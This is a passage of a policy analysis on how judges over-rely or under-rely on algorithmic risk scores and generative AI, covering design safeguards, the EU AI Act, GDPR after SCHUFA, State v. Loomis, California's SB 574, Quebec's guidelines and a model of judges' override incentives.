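A "reflection machine" only asks questions. Before a commissioner accepts advice to set cash bail, it might ask which fact in the affidavit best supports release. A "defeater" presents a specific reason to doubt the advice. One type challenges the data behind the advice, for example by pointing out that the date of birth on a missed-hearing record does not match the defendant's. Another supports a different conclusion, for example by listing ten earlier hearings the defendant attended.

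The first type seems more promising for courts. A mismatched date of birth is much more common when the advice is wrong than when it is right, so it helps the judge tell the two apart. Arguments for the opposite conclusion can be made in almost every case. If the software always produced them, judges might reject more advice, both right and wrong, and as the arithmetic above shows, that quickly becomes harmful when the tool is usually right.

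Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to answer the questions by rote, and that too many objections could overload people or lead them to ignore every objection. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions to keep the answers from becoming routine. Their article makes a philosophical case for these tools and reports no new experiment. *Engaging with AI* also warns that questions may lead people to overthink and rely too little on sound advice.

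### Warnings and information about known errors

Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows machine advice in court only with a series of warnings about its limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Plainer language made no difference, and neither did adding that the predictions had low accuracy. The result was the same whether or not participants first decided without the advice.

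A stronger version, which combined striking graphical warnings with feedback and rewards for accuracy, did lead people to follow the advice less often. But they followed it less when it was closer to the truth. The warnings increased under-reliance, as one would expect from a message that applies to every case and doesn't indicate which predictions are wrong.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had a more encouraging result in a simulated hiring task, where participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some first read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and others received only general information. Those who read about errors checked the underlying information more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not.

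People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this correlation may partly reflect that they were more conscientious to begin with. Kupfer and colleagues do not report in their summary of the results that the error warning itself improved the choices. The dashboard did give participants something to check, which the warnings about bail predictions did not. A warning may be useful mainly when people can easily check the evidence they need to act on it.

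### Letting judges adjust the output

Most of these measures make judges more cautious about advice. Letting people change the output addresses the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Having a little control seemed to make them more tolerant of the algorithm's mistakes.

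Judges already have more control than that, since they can ignore the output entirely, as many in Virginia and Pennsylvania did. The finding is more relevant to a design that asks the judge to correct the score instead of rejecting it. A bail judge might move a failure-to-appear score from 4 to 3 because the defendant has started a steady job, then apply the usual local rule to the new score. The judge would still use most of the tool's information, and the adjustment would show whether the disagreement was about risk or policy.

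Limiting how far judges can adjust a score would preserve more of the tool's accuracy when their corrections are poor, as most overrides were in the mid-Atlantic city. But it would also prevent them from correcting large mistakes. If another man's convictions were wrongly counted and raised a defendant's score from 1 to 5, lowering it by one step would not fix the error. Allowing adjustments could also increase over-reliance, because judges who have improved a score slightly may feel they have checked it properly.

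### Training on where a tool fails

Teaching judges where a tool tends to be wrong could reduce both automation bias and algorithm aversion, whereas telling them only that it is wrong 30% of the time gives them a reason to trust it less in every case. For the PSA, this training might cover defendants who share a name with someone else, and first-time defendants charged with very serious violence, who can receive low scores.

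Yacoby and colleagues' interviews suggest that some judges need to learn the basics first. One objected that a young defendant with no record had a new-arrest score of 2 despite facing only one charge, apparently believing that the score counted charges. The score estimates future risk, which is higher for young defendants. A short lesson could correct that misunderstanding. Another judge considered the PSA "totally not valid" for domestic violence cases. That belief might be right, but a court would have to compare the scores with later outcomes in such cases before teaching it.

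The best evidence that training can change how judges use a tool comes from an experiment in Pakistan, where targeted lessons led judges to ask a chatbot fewer of the questions most likely to produce invented answers. The experiment did not measure how many mistakes judges caught. Understanding a tool also does not guarantee that judges will use what they know, since the US judges who could explain the counterfactuals correctly still ignored them.

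### The measures compared

The table gives the direction of each effect where an experiment measured it, and marks expectations as such.

| Measure | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Tested on judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing advice | Lower in one experiment on food, no significant change in two on guilt | Unclear, may rise | No |
| Score without a recommendation | Expected to fall where the recommendation is wrong | Expected to rise where the recommendation is right | Indirectly, when Kentucky added recommendations |
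| No advice in borderline cases | Falls in a theoretical model | Expected to rise for judges who lose a useful score | No |
| Counterfactual explanations | Not measured, decisions unchanged | Not measured, decisions unchanged | Yes, eight US judges |
| Written explanations | No significant change in one experiment, higher in another | Slightly lower in one experiment | No |
| Forced reflection | Lower in some tasks, no change for psychiatric risk | Can rise | No |
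| Questions and counter-evidence | Expected to fall | May rise | No |
| Wisconsin's written warnings | Bail decisions unchanged | Bail decisions unchanged | No, lay people with jury experience |
| Graphical warnings with feedback and rewards | No clear benefit, although people followed advice less | Higher | No, lay people with jury experience |
| Information about system errors | More checking, effect on decisions unclear | Not measured | No |
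| Adjustable output | May rise | Expected to fall, as people use the algorithm more | No |
| Training on specific weaknesses | Expected to fall, as judges ask fewer risky questions | Not measured | Yes, trial judges in Pakistan |

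## What the law requires now

Legislators and courts have mostly written rules against over-reliance, telling judges to be wary of AI output, to check it, or to keep it out of the decision itself. None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States or Quebec mentions under-reliance. The EU's central duties on AI in courts will not apply until December 2027.

### Which court uses are high-risk in the EU

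The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. SpringLex (2024) reproduces the Act's entry for courts, which covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. The European Commission gives examples through its service desk for the Act:

| Task | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment, or its reasoning | High-risk |
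| Drafting decisions in small claims from templates | High-risk |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | High-risk |
| Searching case law by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Transcribing a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Building a chronology from the evidence | Not high-risk |
| Assigning cases to judges by workload | Not high-risk |
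| Proofreading a judgment | Exempt at most |
| Checking a judge's finished draft for overlooked factual questions | Exempt |

The classification depends on how close the tool comes to the decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that it does not depend on whether a system's design makes people likely to over-rely on the system. The Commission leaves out software that produces chronologies because it only organises the evidence and draws no conclusions. But a chronology that omits a phone call made an hour before an assault could mislead a judge as badly as a poor draft.

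The exemptions cover, among other things, narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to work that a person has already finished. Providers, the companies that develop and sell the systems, decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, and no authority checks that decision before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision can still sway it, and that nobody can easily prove it did not.

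The exemption for checking finished drafts seems sensible, because the judge has to reach a view before the software flags anything. It also makes this design cheaper to supply than a tool that writes the draft. If the software flags nothing, a judge might still take that as proof that nothing is missing, which would be an error of omission.

A court can't avoid the high-risk category by promising that a judge will make the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not affect the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, and even the final guidelines will not be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

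Two kinds of advice fit the scheme poorly. The Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, and a points table like the PSA may not. The classification also depends on a system's intended purpose. If a law clerk privately asks a general chatbot to draft an order, as happened in Judge Wingate's chambers in Mississippi, the provider may never have intended that use. A court that officially adopted the chatbot for drafting could take on the provider's duties, but the Act is hard to apply to use that nobody reports.

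### Who must guard against automation bias

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling those overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

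The legal definition is broader than the one psychologists usually need. A judge who accepts every recommendation without reading the file is "automatically relying" on them. Under the Act, that is an oversight problem even if every recommendation is right and a researcher counting errors would find none.

Article 26 covers deployers, the people or bodies that use a system under their own authority. For a drafting tool, the deployer would usually be the court or the justice ministry. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make their staff aware of the bias to the extent that the deployers control its causes. That reading is plausible, but no EU court has been able to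 confirm it because the duties do not apply yet.

### Why awareness may not be enough

Laux and Ruschemeier's first objection is that awareness of a bias does not prevent it. The experiments on warnings in the previous section support this objection. Laux and Ruschemeier reject reading Article 14 as only a duty to notify, which would let a provider add a sentence about automation bias to the manual and change nothing else. Because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, they argue that providers should have to show that their measures work.

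They also object that the Act names the wrong party. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which can also cause automation bias. Suppose a company sells a court a drafting tool that shows a clear warning and links every statement to its source. The court then doubles the number of orders each judge must sign in a day, and the judges stop opening the links. The court has caused the over-reliance, even though the provider has complied with the wording of Article 14.

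The third difficulty is proving that automation bias occurred. An authority can fine a provider for breaching Article 14, but it can rarely tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias was the cause. Researchers normally identify the bias from many decisions in an experiment, and rerunning a court's procedure as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and how long they spent on each decision. If a log showed that a judge approved a 12-page draft 40 seconds after opening it, an expert could infer that the judge had not reviewed it properly, even without knowing whether the draft was correct.

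In many cases, nobody knows which decision is correct. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that treats a hiring tool as fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which is unfair by the provider's standard. The employer may still conclude that the process was fair, and anti-discrimination law may require a different test. The problem is worse in court, because the only way to establish that a judgment was wrong is through another legal procedure, such as an appeal.

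This last objection is stronger for legal reasoning than for predictions. Researchers have found ways to compare bail judges with algorithms despite the selective labels problem, but they needed large numbers of cases, and their conclusions were about groups of decisions. A regulator investigating one court's new tool would seldom have comparable data, and a defendant challenging one decision never would.

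Laux and Ruschemeier also consider the opposite error, in which people reject a system's output too often. If the law penalises only automation bias, a provider has a reason to design a system that encourages this error. The provider would be safer, but the court would make more mistakes and the people before it might lose their rights. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may focus only on automation bias because the legislature chose to tolerate human error as long as machines do not gain decision-making power. A legislature may reasonably make that choice, but the Act does not state it or set a limit on how much error is acceptable.

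### The delay until December 2027

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones that date to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system listed in Annex III, including those for courts. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amending regulation came into force six days before the original date.

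The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Courts presumably count as public authorities, so a court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 and never changes its design could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

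The regulation also weakens the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which applies to all AI systems and has been in force since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must only "take measures to support" its development, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators concluded that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

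Saving effort here may be unfortunate for courts, since training on where a tool fails could reduce both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Article 4 is also the provision most likely to apply to a clerk using an ordinary chatbot, since it doesn't depend on the high-risk list. But even the old wording didn't specify what staff had to learn, and a general lecture on AI would probably have satisfied it.

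### When a score is already the decision

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already limits extreme reliance on AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. For years, an organisation could argue that Article 22 did not apply if a person formally took the last step.

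In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had accepted that argument, neither company would have been fully answerable, because the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would claim to have decided nothing.

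Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this can be true even if the person who takes the last step has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a court could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, make its staff fully aware of automation bias, and still produce automated decisions under the GDPR. The AI Act concerns how organisations design and staff the system, while *SCHUFA* concerns how much the output determines the result.

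The Court's reasoning suggests that if a judge always follows a score, the score may count as the decision. This reasoning would apply most directly to civil cases. A separate directive governs personal data in criminal cases and has its own rule on automated decisions, which the Court was not interpreting. Nobody has yet established how heavily a judge must rely on a score before it counts as the decision.

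Agreement with the software should not be enough on its own to show that a judge draws strongly on it. Suppose two judges each match the software in 98 of 100 cases. One reads the file and writes down a provisional decision before opening the score, and the cases happen to be easy. The other opens only the score. Only the second judge draws strongly on the software. Officials in Catalonia almost never disagree with a software rating of a prisoner's risk, which is a good reason to investigate, but investigators would need to know what the officials would have decided without the rating.

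For a court worried about Article 22, a record of judges' provisional decisions would be better evidence of human judgment than a higher rate of overrides, and it would not require anyone to reject good advice. Encouraging more overrides would be a mistake unless judges can tell which advice is wrong, because most random overrides of a usually accurate tool are errors.

### Wisconsin's written warnings

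The best-known US judgment on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a car that police linked to a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge referred to his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, and sent him to prison. Loomis argued that using the scores was unfair because he could not challenge their accuracy when the company kept its formula secret, and because they described groups rather than him.

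The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must explain what other factors support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge in writing that:

- the company treats the method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
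- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders as higher-risk too often;
- they compare the offender with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- the state's corrections department adopted COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

All five points are reasons to give the score less weight, but none helps a judge decide whether a particular offender's score is wrong. The warning about minority offenders comes closest, yet a judge who wanted to act on it would not know whether a given offender's score needed adjusting, or by how much.

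In the experiment described in the previous section, these warnings did not change lay people's bail decisions. Sentencing judges might respond differently because they see the same text in report after report, and could learn either to take it seriously or to skip it. The judgment also requires judges to state independent grounds, which at least makes them think about something besides the score.

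### US rules on judges' use of generative AI

The US federal judiciary has issued general guidance rather than detailed rules. In July 2025 its Administrative Office sent courts interim guidance that allows judges to use and experiment with AI. The guidance cautions them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, recommends that they verify the output independently, and states that they remain accountable for it. It also encourages each court to write its own policy. In a survey of federal judges that December, about a quarter still had no official policy for their chambers.

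Some practical advice for judges goes further. eDiscovery Today (2026) describes a guide that lists 19 uses of generative AI, including checking citations and drafting routine orders, with safeguards for each. According to the R Street Institute, federal magistrate judge Allison Goddard keeps an AI model open all day to search case records, and Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Texas uses one to draft questions for hearings. Both refuse to use AI for decisions such as bail.

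State rules vary widely. R Street reports that courts or bar associations in 38 states have some policy or guidance on AI for legal professionals, and that 70% of state courts still forbid employees to use AI tools for court business. A ban that staff obey eliminates over-reliance on those tools, but it also prevents anyone from benefiting when the tools are right.

California's SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is a law about AI in courts that regulates almost everyone except judges. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties choose instead of a court, may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. R Street described the bill as placing this ban on judges, but the signed version places it on arbitrators. Before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record, arbitrators must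 also tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

The law's only requirement concerning judges is that the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, revisit Standard 10.80 in public. Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass Senate, head to Assembly* describes that standard as the judiciary's own guardrails for generative AI in adjudicative tasks. The council must revise the standard "as necessary", so it could lawfully conclude that little needs to change.

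SB 574 may still protect judges from other people's over-reliance. It requires lawyers to check AI output, bars them from filing citations they have not personally verified, and requires them to disclose to the court any use of generative AI in documents they submit. The verification duty should keep some invented cases from reaching judges. The disclosure is less useful because, if most lawyers use AI for something, most filings will carry the same notice, which won't help a judge decide which citations to check.

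The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 574* (2026), shows that legislators had over-reliance in mind. It refers to lawyers and judges "carelessly relying on errant outputs". According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574*, an earlier version of the bill also included an instruction to arbitrators not to assume that a source exists if the tool can't supply one that they can verify. The legislature left that clause out of the final law, although it was more useful than a general ban on delegation because it addressed a specific and common failure.

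### Quebec's limits and a more permissive framework

Quebec's courts have taken one of the strictest positions on judges' use of generative AI. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec decision cited cases that did not exist, which raised the possibility that a judge had used AI. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that this made work on common rules more urgent. The chief judges of the province's courts signed the resulting guidelines, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, on 31 August. The guidelines are non-binding recommendations.

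They advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, working out who should win, or drafting the reasons for a decision. Judges may consider it for minor tasks, such as correcting the language of their own texts, finding information in a specified document, or writing a purely descriptive summary. They should check everything against the original source. They should also keep draft judgments and notes on current cases out of these tools, partly because Quebec's courts have no approved, secure system of their own.

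The guidelines allow an AI tool to summarize what a witness said, and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. In practice the two tasks overlap, because software can't reduce three hours of testimony to a page without treating some statements as more important than others. The main safeguard is the instruction to return to the recording or transcript, though the guidelines acknowledge that such checks can cancel out the time saved.

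Quebec and the EU also differ on particular tasks. The Commission sees little risk in software that proofreads a judgment, while Quebec's judges should not put a draft judgment into an AI tool at all. The Commission lets software build a chronology from the evidence without the duties that apply to high-risk systems. In Quebec, the judge should first identify the events that belong in the chronology, which protects better against omissions but saves less work.

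To counter anchoring, an optional checklist at the end of the guidelines covers whether the judge analysed the matter before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis. Deciding first has had mixed results in experiments, but a record would at least show whether the tool changed the judge's mind. Neither the AI Act nor *Loomis* specifies such a step.

The guidelines repeatedly advise judges to abstain when in doubt. That is sensible for a confidential file, where one mistake could expose someone's medical history. As a general rule, it favours under-reliance, because a doubtful judge gives up the tool's right answers along with its wrong ones. It may also be hard to maintain. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) found that several judges had been using AI tools without oversight as early as 2024. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot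 project* (Millán, 2025) reports that the court responded with a supervised trial that let some 20 judges use AI for research, translation and draft judgments. The new guidelines are narrower than that trial.

The National Center for State Courts, a US organisation that advises state courts, permits more. The version of its framework that R Street reproduces allows AI to be used for legal research and drafting opinions if a person actively verifies the accuracy of the output. It prohibits only fully automated decisions on matters such as imprisonment, family relations and health. A judge in a court that adopted this framework could ask for a complete draft opinion, which Quebec advises against and the EU will allow subject to its duties for high-risk systems. The judge would get more help but would also have many more statements to check, and the framework depends on that checking.

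### Which error each rule addresses

The last column gives expected effects, except for *Loomis*, where an experiment measured one.

| Rule | Error it targets | Effect on under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Over-reliance, through awareness of automation bias | May rise if providers encourage too much scepticism |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Neither by name | May fall if training covers a tool's strengths as well as its failures |
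| AI Act, Article 4 | Neither by name | May fall with good training |
| GDPR, Article 22, after *SCHUFA* | Over-reliance so strong that the score settles the case | May rise if officials override advice to look independent |
| *Loomis* warnings | Over-reliance | Bail decisions unchanged among lay people |
| US federal interim guidance | Over-reliance, through verification | Unclear, since judges may still experiment |
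| California's SB 574 | Over-reliance by lawyers and arbitrators | May rise among arbitrators who avoid AI altogether |
| Quebec guidelines | Over-reliance, through limits on use | Expected to rise where a tool would have been right |
| National Center for State Courts framework | Over-reliance, through verification | Lower than under a ban |

There are defensible reasons for this imbalance. If a judge ignores a correct AI answer, the case proceeds as it would have without the tool, whereas adopting an invented citation adds a new kind of mistake and damages the court's authority. Judges also have a duty to decide for themselves, which would matter even if the software were more accurate.

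That argument is weaker for risk scores. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city predicted less accurately than the algorithm, and by ignoring it they kept people in jail who were safer than some of those they released. Deciding without an algorithm is the traditional practice, but that doesn't make the harm smaller. A rule designed for invented citations could make such judges more confident in their less accurate predictions.

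### Why a human presence reassures the public

Most of these rules assume that using AI is acceptable if a human makes the decision. Research suggests that the public agrees, but for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found through experiments that ordinary people consider a hearing before an AI judge less fair than one before a human. They called this difference a human–AI fairness gap.

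Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether the fairness gap disappears when a human judge consults an algorithm but still makes the final decision. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. According to a notice for a seminar on the research, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others.

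The combined procedure closed the gap even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation. It closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

This matters for duties of human oversight because a court could satisfy public opinion with very little review. Suppose a judge spends ten seconds on each recommendation and corrects none of the wrong ones. The errors would be the same as under full automation, but these results suggest most people would consider the procedure about as fair as an ordinary court. A court that measured its success by public confidence would have no reason to give the judge more time.

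The participants were judging descriptions of other people's cases. A defendant who learned that a judge had spent ten seconds on a detention order might react differently. The earlier experiments give some reason to expect this, since people in them seemed to prefer human judges largely because they believed humans were more accurate and thorough. If people also approve of a combined procedure because of that belief, they may be crediting the judge with checks that never took place.

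## Duties to give reasons, blame for errors and monitoring of overrides

Laws that keep a human judge in charge don't settle how sure the judge must be that AI advice is wrong before overriding it. How sure a judge needs to be depends partly on the consequences for the judge. If overriding brings extra paperwork, and more criticism when the case goes badly, a judge will follow some advice that looks doubtful. Duties to give reasons, rules on responsibility and systems for checking decisions all change those consequences, sometimes unintentionally.

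### A simple model of the override decision

Suppose a judge has read the file and thinks the advice has a probability $q$ of being wrong. The judge expects blame of $b_f$ for following wrong advice and $b_o$ for overriding right advice. Giving reasons takes effort, which costs $c_f$ after following and $c_o$ after overriding. An override is a mistake only if the advice was right, so its expected cost is $(1-q)\,b_o + c_o$. Following has an expected cost of $q\,b_f + c_f$. The judge overrides when the first is smaller, which means when

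$$q > \frac{b_o + c_o - c_f}{b_o + b_f}$$

If either mistake carries blame of 1 and the judge doesn't have to write reasons, the threshold is 0.5, so the judge overrides whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. The table shows what happens if writing reasons adds a burden of 0.1, and if following the advice halves the blame for a mistake, as in Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky. The numbers are only illustrative.

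| Who must give reasons | Threshold with equal blame | Threshold if following halves the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Judges who override | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Judges who follow | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Every judge | 0.50 | 0.67 |

At a threshold of 0.73, the judge follows advice that they believe has a 70% chance of being wrong. With these numbers, blame causes most of the shift and paperwork causes little of it.

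A higher threshold for overriding advice can add mistakes if the judge's estimates are accurate, but it can prevent them if the judge is overconfident. If a judge puts the chance of wrong advice at 60% in each of 20 cases, the judge will override all 20 with a threshold of 0.5 and none with a threshold of 0.73. If the estimate is accurate, the advice is wrong in 12 cases, so the higher threshold raises the number of mistakes from 8 to 12. But if the judge is overconfident and the advice is wrong in only 4, the higher threshold reduces mistakes from 16 to 4. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city were probably closer to the overconfident judge, since their overrides made predictions worse.

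The model also assumes, unfairly, that judges care only about blame and effort. Suppose a judge minds the mistake itself twice as much as the full blame for it. Adding 2 to the loss from either mistake lowers the threshold from 0.73 to 3.1/5.5 = 0.56, so procedure matters much less to this judge.

In bail decisions, blame depends more on whether anyone can see the mistake than on whether the judge followed the advice. The Minneapolis Fed describes the case of Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if released, so nobody can blame the judge if detaining him was a mistake.

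Suppose a mistaken release brings blame of 1 and a mistaken detention only 0.1. A judge trying to minimize blame will override advice to detain only when at least 91% sure that it is wrong (1/1.1), but will override advice to release when only 9% sure (0.1/1.1). Now add a duty to explain overrides, which again burdens the judge as much as 0.1 of blame. The threshold for overriding advice to release rises to 18%, but the threshold for overriding advice to detain reaches 100%, so the judge has no reason to release anyone against advice even when certain that the advice is wrong. A rule that looks neutral can therefore do the most harm to people whom a tool wrongly marks as dangerous.

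### Reasons for overriding, for following, or for both

The New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021) require a court that enters an order "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" to give its reasons in the document that authorises the defendant's release. A 2018 opinion from the New Jersey Courts repeats this duty and adds that recommendations do not replace the judge's discretion.

The same opinion explains that some charges, such as carjacking, escape and first-degree robbery, lead to a recommendation against release whatever the PSA score. A judge who releases a low-scoring person accused of carjacking must therefore explain departing from a rule about charges, even if the judge accepts the risk score. The explanation would still be useful to anyone reviewing the framework. If dozens of judges write that the score was low and the robbery involved no weapon, the state's judiciary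 may want to change the list of charges.

Kentucky's 2011 law also required reasons only for overrides, but two words were enough. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from such a short explanation. Writing one also takes almost no effort, so the paperwork probably explains little of the shift in judges' decisions there.

*Loomis* comes closest to a duty to explain why a judge followed the algorithm's advice, since it requires Wisconsin judges to state independent grounds for the sentence. A judge who has worked through the file can do this in a minute. A judge who simply deferred to the score can also find reasons afterwards without much difficulty, because the gravity of the offence and the offender's record are nearly always available. The duty therefore probably catches only cases in which nothing except the score supports the result.

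If judges had to explain both accepting and rejecting advice, the two burdens would cancel out in the model, leaving the threshold where blame alone puts it. Reviewers could also compare judges' reasons for accepting advice with their reasons for rejecting it. Many courts must already give reasons for their judgments, which has part of this effect, but a judge can do so without mentioning the software. Quebec's optional checklist comes closer, because it includes a record of the judge's own analysis, whatever the tool then produces. The main objection is that explanations take up court time. One extra minute in each of 10,000 bail hearings a year would add up to 167 hours, and in a hearing of three to seven minutes it would displace something else, perhaps the defence lawyer's account of the defendant's job.

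Bail law has a better answer to the problem of invisible mistakes. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 requires written reasons for every order to detain someone before trial, and New Jersey has a similar provision. This duty depends on the judge's decision, not on the advice. In the example with unequal blame, if writing reasons adds a burden of 0.1 to every detention, the threshold for rejecting advice to detain falls from 91% to 82% and the threshold for rejecting advice to release rises from 9% to 18%, so both move towards 50%. A duty to give reasons only for overrides improves one threshold and makes the other worse.

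A duty to give reasons might also change $q$ itself. A judge who has to name the fact that justifies an override may notice that there isn't one, or may become more attached to a bad argument after writing it down. The evidence on forced reflection is mixed, and it comes mostly from people who are not judges.

### Elections and other forms of accountability

In the model, blame that falls equally on both mistakes leaves the threshold at 0.5. Such blame might still improve decisions by making people check more carefully. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flying task in which an automated aid sometimes failed. People who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. The participants could check the aid against instruments that were always right,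 and the experimenters could see every mistake. Neither is possible in a bail court, which limits what the experiment shows about judges, though later writers often cite it as proof that accountability reduces automation bias.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges around the time of a competitive partisan election. Just before the election, judges who were up for reelection became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward, and pretrial misconduct rates changed little.

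The data cover 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019 before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced reelection in 2017. Angelova and colleagues compared quarterly changes in those 17 judges' decisions with changes in the other 38 judges' decisions, so a crime wave or new policy that affected everyone should not distort the result. Over the whole period, both groups released about two-thirds of the people the algorithm recommended detaining and overrode it in 23% of cases.

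The flat misconduct rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of cases. If the election cut releases in those cases by 10 percentage points, judges would have detained 2 more people per 100 hearings. Even if 30% of them would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, misconduct would have fallen by only 0.6 per 100 hearings. A change that small is easy to miss among 17 judges, so the extra detentions may have been as justified as any others.

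The timing is better evidence of the judges' motives, because the algorithm was no more accurate in the weeks before the election than in the months after it. A judge who had learned to trust it would have kept following it after the election, so these judges seem to have wanted protection from a visible mistake. That fits the asymmetry in the model, where more blame for mistaken releases makes advice to detain harder to reject. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny won't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

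Career pressure also affects judges who don't use an algorithm. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (2021) analyzed about 38,000 decisions by New York's intermediate appeals courts from 2003 to 2017. These judges need the governor to reappoint them. They were 1.8 percentage points less likely to vote for a defendant in a reappointment year than at other times, and 1.6 points less likely in the year before. An algorithm doesn't create this pressure, but a judge who feels it may use the algorithm to decide which defendants to treat severely, which could even be better than treating everyone severely.

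Voters may not blame a judge less for following the advice. In survey experiments, Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. If an algorithm had recommended probation, people blamed the judge about 9% more than if the judge had decided alone. If it had recommended jail and the judge had overridden it, they blamed the judge about 6% more. Both effects were small, and a later sample showed no significant difference. People who blamed a judge for agreeing with the algorithm seemed to think the judge had given up the duty to decide.

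So the blame shield may be mainly a mistaken belief among judges. That would be enough to explain what happened in Kentucky, since judges act on the blame they expect. Newspapers, party officials and rival candidates may also react differently from survey respondents. But if judges are mistaken, telling them so would be an easy way to bring $b_f$ closer to $b_o$, though with some risk where the advice is usually better than the judge's own decision.

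### Lawsuits, disclosure and appeal

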